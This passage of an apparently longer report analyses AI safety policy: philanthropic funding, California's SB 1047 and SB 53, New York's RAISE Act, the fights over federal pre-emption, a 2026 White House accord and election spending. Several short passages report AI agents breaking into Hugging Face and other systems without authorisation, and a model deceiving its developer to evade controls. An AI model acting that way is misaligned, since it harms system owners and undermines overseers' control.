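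Cheaper research doesn't make it easier to choose what to fund. The small grant programme grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33, according to Manifund. In its current call for founders, Coefficient Giving automatically discards proposals that look AI-generated. Berger writes that even a good paper on using AI labour for safety is far from a plan for spending money on it, and he wants more researchers on his own staff to turn such papers into plans.

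The difficulty of judging grants also affects how funders describe their successes. In 2023 four people who make grants through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) links that grant to Resolution's $160 million from Coefficient Giving, and argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because a few grants produce most of it. Judging the programme also requires counting its failures, as with famous campaigns. The $160 million is evidence that another donor believes in the work of a larger organisation, but it is not yet clear whether that work makes AI safer.

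## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: one AI safety bill vetoed, the next signed

Donor-funded researchers had promoted two tools for governing AI, the compute threshold and the written company safety policy, but in early 2024 no American statute used either. That February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to guard against catastrophes and allowed California's attorney general to sue those that failed to. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote.

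### The sponsors and their donors

In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and organising its supporters. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the public to share in the benefits of AI.

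Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, traces SB 1047 to "AI salons" that Wiener attended in San Francisco in 2023 and to an acquaintance of the blogger who explained the risks to him. The sponsors supplied much of the detail, and the progressive group contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that academics could use. Donors can therefore claim credit for helping to write and promote the bill, but probably not for first interesting Wiener in the subject.

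Fortune (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. The Center's Action Fund is a separate 501(c)(4) organisation, so outsiders can trace the money to the Center but not into the campaign. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, lists the progressive group's parent among its partners. Omidyar Network says it invested more than $10 million in California organisations over 18 months, but that total covers many technology issues.

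### What SB 1047 would have required

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check.

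Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

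The attorney general could have asked a court for damages or for an order to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat.

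Wiener had already softened the bill by then. An earlier version, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to review developers' yearly certificates and charge developers fees. The final text replaced it with a nine-member board whose main task was to approve updates to the thresholds. Amendments in August also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty of reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law. Anthropic had criticised the earlier text but gave the bill cautious support after Wiener adopted many of its suggestions.

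### The opposition in the summer of 2024

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto*. Pluribus News reported that the venture capital industry, led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, then mobilised against it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, mocked its backers' links to effective altruism. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did eight Democratic members of Congress from California and, separately, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

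Many opponents argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. In an article for Fortune, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that its "kill switch" would harm open-source developers. The bill's text only partly supports her. The shutdown duty covered only models a developer still controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. But the duty of care covered downloaded copies, including modified ones unless someone else had spent more than $10 million and a great deal of computing power on adapting them. Meta, which released its models openly, therefore had good reason to worry about what others might do with them.

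The bill had some unusual supporters, including Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. After opponents released a poll that described the bill in loaded terms, people from both camps agreed on neutral wording for a new poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. In late August the bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Eight more senators voted against it than in May, so the opponents may have changed some minds.

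Public filings don't show how much either side spent on SB 1047, because companies that lobby in California report a total for each quarter and list the bills they worked on without dividing the money between them. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reported that Google spent $10.7 million from July to September 2024, its highest quarterly total in the state, but Google was also fighting a bill that would have made technology companies pay news publishers. CalMatters (2024) reported that Amazon spent more than $918,000 that quarter, and LAist, which carried the same article, put Meta's spending at nearly $366,000. Together the three companies spent about $12 million. If a twentieth of that went on SB 1047, they spent about $600,000 on it, but the real share could be much higher or lower.

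### Newsom's reasons and the rival explanations

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power rather than the danger they posed. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It also treated large models the same whether they were used in high-risk settings or for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading, but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

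People who had campaigned for the bill did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody opposed the bill for doing too little about small models, and points instead to Newsom's friends and donors. Ron Conway, a technology investor who lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Reid Hoffman, another wealthy investor, also opposed it. This account of who had influence with Newsom is plausible, but it comes from the losing side and includes no direct evidence that he vetoed the bill as a favour.

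Others shared Newsom's stated view. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that SB 53 exempted small developers with powerful models, and said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. They may have preferred this argument because a bill covering everyone is harder to pass.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is a better reason to doubt his explanation. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it targets large developers even more narrowly than SB 1047. If that narrow focus had been his main objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. He most likely objected to the provisions that SB 53 leaves out, especially the duty of care and the large penalties, although the study he commissioned may also have reassured him.

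The legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had won enough votes in the Senate but was five short in the Assembly. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades, so in practice the campaign depended on one person, who governs 39 million people and is much harder to reach than a state legislator.

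### The governor's working group

Newsom had asked three scholars to advise the state on AI: Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), appeared in June 2025. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill.

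The report recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and that developers report serious incidents. It argued that evidence could include modelling, simulations and lessons from other industries, not only harm that has already happened. The tobacco industry, for example, had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. The report also advised the state to build in ways to update any threshold or replace it with a different measure.

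Research donors had a modest part in this. Reviewers of the draft included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had helped to found. Their organisations had studied frontier models for years and could comment when the governor's advisers needed it. Nobody has shown that any particular recommendation came from them.

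A lack of knowledge was probably also not what had held California back. SB 1047 would already have required published safety plans and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers. The report gave these ideas the backing of scholars Newsom had chosen himself, including one who had criticized SB 1047. It therefore probably did more to help the ideas get adopted than to inform the state. A donor who had paid an advocacy group for the same findings might have achieved very little.

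### How SB 53 changed on the way to signature

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with two parts of the earlier bill that were easier to pass, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the big technology companies said little about the whistleblower clauses, even in long letters against SB 1047. The Senate approved the new bill unanimously in May. In July, after the working group reported, Wiener added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

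Encode and the progressive group were sponsors again, but a newer organisation, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists more than 50 supporters, including donor-funded groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, as well as trade unions, parents' groups and the University of California. Anthropic also supported the bill and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

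The committee also lists the concessions Wiener made in early September to reduce opposition. He removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had hurt someone, and made the duties for smaller developers much lighter. Several business groups still opposed the bill or asked for further changes, but they thanked Wiener for the amendments. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as for SB 1047. The legislature passed both bills, so the different outcome came from the governor's decision.

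| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Testing | Test for critical harms before release, with records that let others repeat the tests | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and summarise the results at release |
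| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down fully before training starts | No requirement |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; state could seek damages and court orders | Duty to follow the company's own framework; state can seek penalties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some near misses | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
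| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the training run's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The penalties differ more than any other provision. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest that SB 53 can fine, earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. If a company could avoid a month's delay that would cost it $50 million by skipping a test it had promised to run, a $1 million fine would not make the test worth running, even if the state were certain to catch the violation. SB 53, which the committee said "takes a very light-touch approach", relies on a company's fear of embarrassment, of losing customers or of harsher laws later.

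### Whether the first campaign failed

SB 1047's sponsors spent most of a year on the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. But he signed SB 53 only about 19 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, which is quick compared with the federal campaigns that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. A funder who stopped paying for the campaign in October 2024 because SB 1047 had failed would have left about a year before the campaign produced SB 53.

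There is fairly strong evidence that the first campaign prepared the way for the second. In his veto message, Newsom publicly committed to "proactive guardrails", and he promised to work with the legislature on them. SB 53 had the same author as SB 1047, two of the same sponsors and some of the same text. On the day of the veto, SB 1047's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, announced in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that they would keep working on legislation. When SB 53 passed, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described it as the conclusion of a "multi-year campaign".

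The sponsors of SB 1047 have an obvious interest in crediting it for SB 53. California might have passed a disclosure law anyway, since the largest companies had already promised to publish safety policies and Wiener was a productive legislator with an interest in AI. But the working group existed because of the veto, and Newsom probably wouldn't have asked for its advice on frontier models in September 2024 if no bill had been on his desk. The campaign for SB 1047 probably brought SB 53 forward by at least a year or two, though nobody can test this.

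A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to ask for more than the governor is likely to accept. Suppose a strong law is worth 1 and a weak one 0.2. A sponsor who asks for the strong law has a 30% chance of getting it and, if the governor vetoes it, a 50% chance of getting the weak one later. The expected value is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.37. Asking only for the weak law, with a 70% chance of success, has an expected value of 0.14. Asking for the strong law is better unless its chance of being signed is below about 4%. If the weak law is worth 0.6, that threshold rises to 17%.

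The calculation omits the harm from provoking opponents and from attacks on the sponsors' donors. It also holds only if a veto does not ruin the weaker bill's chances. That was true in California, where the governor said he wanted to act, but the sponsors would have achieved much less under a governor who rejected the whole idea.

Those who say SB 53 gave up what mattered are right about liability. Under SB 1047, a company could have followed its own plan and still have broken the law if the plan was careless. Under SB 53, a company can write a weak plan, publish it and follow it without breaking the law. It can also weaken a strong plan, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but people usually can't sue until they have been harmed.

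SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements, but these losses matter less. Companies can already switch off models that they run on their own computers, and no shutdown feature would stop a thief who had copied one. The audits would have started in January 2026, when few firms knew how to audit an AI developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed waiting until 2030 for that reason. The blogger thezvi, who supported SB 1047, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a policy, say what it was and follow it. SB 53 keeps those requirements, so it may have preserved more of the first bill than its critics acknowledge, though it dropped the part that would have cost a careless company a lot of money.

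### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which most had already done voluntarily. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), but said the companies' reporting was not consistent enough. Anthropic gave a better argument for requiring what companies already do. It said that as models become more powerful, developers may be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If so, SB 53's main effect is to make backsliding public, though this will be hard to observe until a company tries it.

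The first public dispute came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Under SB 53 the attorney general could take a similar complaint to court, whereas previously a watchdog could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. However, a fine of up to $1 million would mean little to a company of OpenAI's size.

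The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much the September amendments narrowed the reporting rules. SB 53 requires a report if stolen model weights or a loss of control cause death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage meets none of these conditions. SB 53 also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own without a user's request and the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could argue about either definition, but SB 1047 was much more likely to have covered an incident like this.

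California's Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature its first summary of incident reports in 2027, without naming the companies. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports, and the Department of Technology must advise each year on whether SB 53's definitions are out of date. The department can only recommend changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold itself. CalCompute cannot start until the legislature funds it.

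### New York, Illinois and California's second round

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was the first to follow, with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature had passed in June 2025. Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored the bill in the Assembly. It required incident reports within 72 hours and safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

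Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Adopting California's compromise as the standard may have made the act easier to sign but also weakened it. Donors should count both effects if their work on SB 1047 and SB 53 led to them.

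A second state with similar duties adds little new information, because a company can publish the same framework for both, but it makes the rules more durable. If each state had a 10% chance of repealing its law within five years, and the decisions were independent, the chance of both laws being repealed would be 1%. Federal pre-emption could remove both at once, though MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in the two states could be easier to defend against it.

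The working group had noted in 2025 that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering annual outside audits. Illinois followed with its own measure, SB 315, in 2026. That year California also returned to independent checks, which SB 53 had left out, through two bills first introduced in 2025. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had analysed SB 53, began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

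As introduced, both bills would have helped to create a supply of auditors whom the state could recognise, but neither would have forced a developer to hire one. The committee delayed compulsory audits until 2030 because of the lack of such auditors. Donors who fund independent testing organisations are trying to reduce the same shortage. A future legislature will find it easier to restore the audits from SB 1047 if qualified people are already doing the work.

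## Advocacy to national governments on AI since 2023

Congress can override SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so the groups behind such laws also needed national governments to act, or at least not to interfere. In 2023 few ministers or legislators had firm views on advanced AI, and small non-profits could get them to listen. By 2025 the industry had organised and the American president had taken its side. The same groups then spent much of their effort stopping Congress from overriding state laws.

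### The open letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute was well funded, having received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no laboratory paused.

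The letter had more effect on legislators who were already writing a law. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied that they shared some of its concerns. They promised rules for very powerful models and asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a summit.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund later sponsored SB 1047, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Open Philanthropy had given the centre just over $5 million in late 2022, but that grant supported all its work, and a one-sentence statement can't have cost much. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual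 address that September.

That shows only that she had noticed the statement. The company heads were also speaking to governments directly, and several had met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, six days before the statement appeared. The centre contributed a text short enough for competitors to sign together. The statement carried weight because of who signed it, and a donor could not have bought their signatures.

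### Britain's summit and safety institute

Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement. In June Sunak announced a summit, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

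Donor-funded groups had done some of the groundwork. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had been advising officials on extreme risks, and the government had already said in its 2021 AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of misaligned AI seriously. The taskforce then recruited partners quickly, and by September they included the Center for AI Safety and the testing team that became METR. Both could start work because donors had been paying their staff.

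Sunak had his own reasons for setting up the taskforce. He wanted Britain to lead on something after Brexit, and ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. But donors' spending could have been worthwhile even if it had only a small influence on his decision. The taskforce's £100 million was worth about $125 million, so if donors had spent $10 million on the British groups, they would have broken even in research money alone by raising the chance of the taskforce by eight percentage points.

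The institute also survived a change of governing party in July 2024, but its remit narrowed. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. That month, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the next major summit, in Paris.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, such as sorting job applications. It barely covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute argued that this would make small firms using these models responsible for faults that only the developers could fix. In the first half of 2022, France added provisions on general-purpose AI while chairing the negotiations between member states.

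ChatGPT appeared about six months later, so it cannot explain why governments first took up the subject, but it helps explain why the European Parliament went much further in June 2023. Consumer groups and academics had made the same argument as the institute, and smaller European firms had an interest in shifting duties to the big developers. The reply to the open letter is the most direct evidence that the institute influenced Parliament's text, but Parliament might have covered these models anyway.

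By late 2023 France and Germany had start-ups to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that were building their own AI models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models in the EU's AI Act with codes of conduct. The final text, agreed in December, still requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

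The institute's Brussels team was small. If, for illustration, five people worked on the act for two and a half years at €150,000 each a year, and raised the chance of including general-purpose models by five percentage points, each point would have cost about €375,000. Kang estimated a cost of about $2.5 million a point for energy lobbying in Congress, where every side was already active. The five points are a guess, but the comparison illustrates how much cheaper influence could be before companies and governments had chosen their positions.

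### The moratorium of 2025

Views hardened against AI regulation faster in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. The ban would have made SB 53, then before California's legislature, unenforceable for that period. In a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), business associations supported the ban, citing more than 1,000 state AI bills that year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also backed it.

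Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban on state AI regulation to federal grants to satisfy the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of reconciliation bills. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired. Opponents warned that states regulating AI could lose their share not only of the $500 million set aside for AI but also of $42 billion in broadband money.

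Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four of them voting with the 47 Democrats could remove the ban. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had rebelled, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee would be the fourth. She agreed a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, then abandoned it within about a day. Cruz claimed the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not changed her mind, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

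Advocacy groups told Blackburn that the compromise would still endanger Tennessee's laws protecting children and musicians, while the podcaster Steve Bannon and others on the populist right contacted her office in outrage. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson's account that, once the ban was doomed, senators voted together to save face.

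The moratorium's opponents had little in common. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. More than 130 organisations signed a letter against it, including the civil rights group NAACP, Greenpeace USA, the Center for Arizona Policy, musicians' groups, teachers' unions and a public library in Pennsylvania. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, were among the few signatories that worked mainly on AI.

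ARI says in MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that it helped to organise that letter and another from 260 state legislators, gathered more than 25,000 petitions, and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers days before the vote. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* also names Encode and ARI among the organisers of the legislators' letter, so the claim about co-ordination is well supported.

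It is harder to say that the safety groups changed the result. Governors and attorneys general had their own powers to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* describes how the conservative activist Mike Davis urged Bannon's viewers to call their senators and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. No safety group could have done this as well. The groups also had the easier task of stopping a bill rather than passing one. Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy usually survives, and opponents of a bill needn't agree on what should replace it.

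*AI moratorium stripped from BBB* also notes that hardly anyone involved in the campaign mentioned catastrophic risk. The coalition talked about children, copyright and the power of large companies. This was a sensible way to win the vote, but it affected later events.

### Pre-emption by executive order

Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, brought together more than 250 organisations to oppose it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) publicised a letter against the ban from 280 state lawmakers, 103 of them Republicans, in *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

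President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

The order asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI. Child safety had been the coalition's most prominent argument. State laws on catastrophic risk, which nobody had campaigned loudly for, were not exempted. A coalition that relies on allies with other concerns can break up once opponents satisfy those concerns.

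Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued since the executive order appeared that it cannot cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had settled the matter by late November 2026, but the pressure worked in some states without a ruling. After Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026 with one that dropped many of its testing requirements.

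In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop an AI bill. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had proposed the bill, which was much like SB 53 and used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the administration declared itself "categorically opposed". In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did him little harm with voters.

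| Attempt to override state laws | Method | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcement, then five | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, 2025 | Ban attached to military spending | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and withheld grants | In force; no court ruling |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Three-year freeze | Draft for discussion in the House |
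| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | A co-author is rewriting it |

### The bargain over a federal law

Industry groups argue for a single national rule mainly on cost. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) says that differing state rules raise prices for consumers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much he thinks state laws slow adoption.

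Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with others. In return, the bill would place duties on the largest developers, including risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California's SB 53 does not require audits, so a donor who cares only about catastrophic risk might gain from trading it for a national law that does, provided Congress kept that law up to date. Fiefia doubts Congress would. Discussing a proposed three-year freeze, he called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

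On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode and others had gathered thousands of petitions against the three-year freeze from voters in her state, Massachusetts, according to ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. But the petitions concerned a different bill, and the election is the simpler explanation for her outline. Two weeks before she published it, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and no longer needed to offer Republicans so much.

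*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans if everyone voted. Obernolte has not endorsed Trahan's changes. None of the three speakers on Keith's panel, who included Butler and the trade group's president, was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. Stopping a federal ban on state laws has become much easier since 2025, but passing a federal safety law is still hard.

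### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI. More than 60 of his prominent supporters, including Bannon, had urged him to have the government test and approve powerful models. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Fortune, 2026) reports that he dropped the order after technology investors and executives objected. Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other companies' models turned out to have entered real systems too. Employees of AI companies signed the public statement "Pacing the Frontier". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

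Advocacy groups had much the same budgets and arguments in September as in May, so the break-ins are the most obvious reason for the change. The accord's text supports this, since it includes a request that companies keep their models from entering technical systems in unintended ways. Two other things had changed. An election was five weeks away, and a voluntary agreement was less demanding for the companies than an order might have been.

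Only groups that already had expert staff could use this opening quickly, as the teams from METR and Redwood did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. A donor who offered $50 million the morning after the attack could not have created such a team in time. The accord requires each company to work with an outside auditor, and at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire theirs by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That deadline is 93 days after the signing, which is long enough for an existing testing group to win a contract but not for a new one to recruit and train people.

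In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, giving advocates another opening. The caucus plans to investigate incidents quickly through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. Members will call the groups whose experts they already know.

### Whether a voluntary accord counts as a result

The accord has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Companies will therefore choose who examines them and probably how. The deadlines are also less firm than they look, since the companies only "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

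Even so, the accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, by providing for outside audits. A donor should credit it only with what the companies would not have done anyway. Most already had internal safety teams, so the first two layers may change little. An outside auditor who reports to directors could change more, if the auditor can see unreleased models and the directors are willing to delay a launch.

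The larger weakness is that the promises may not last. Suppose each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promises each year. After two years, each would have an 81% chance of still keeping them, but the chance that all six were would be only 28%. Average compliance of 81% would be good for ordinary product safety, but it is much less reassuring when one company's model could do catastrophic damage and any company that drops its audits can release models sooner than the rest.

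The accord could also make a law less likely, if Congress decides that the White House has dealt with the problem. Or it could make a law easier to pass, because the companies should have auditors under contract by early 2027, and the shortage of auditors would then be a weaker objection to compulsory audits than it was in California. If a company misses a deadline, advocates can show the new Congress a specific broken promise, and if every company meets its deadlines, they can ask why a law requiring the same thing would be a burden.

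## Election spending for and against AI regulation

Whether Congress turns the promises of the White House accord into law depends on who its members are and what they fear, and donors have tried to influence both through super PACs. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of these committees together spent more than $100 million on opposite sides of AI regulation.

Because super PACs must act independently of candidates, they mostly buy their own advertisements. These could change policy by helping to elect an ally who writes or votes for bills the donors want. They could also deter other politicians from opposing the donors, after seeing a colleague do so and lose. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, who thinks the spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

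A hypothetical example shows why deterrence is attractive. Suppose $1 million of advertising raises an ally's chance of winning by five percentage points, and the ally is 50 points more likely than the rival to vote for a bill. The money adds 0.025 expected votes, at a cost of $40 million per vote. Suppose instead that an $8 million campaign against one well-known politician makes each of the 535 members of Congress half a point less likely to support the bill. The bill loses about 2.7 expected votes, at a cost of about $3 million per vote. However, deterrence works only if politicians believe that the money caused the defeat.

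### Carrick Flynn's primary in 2022

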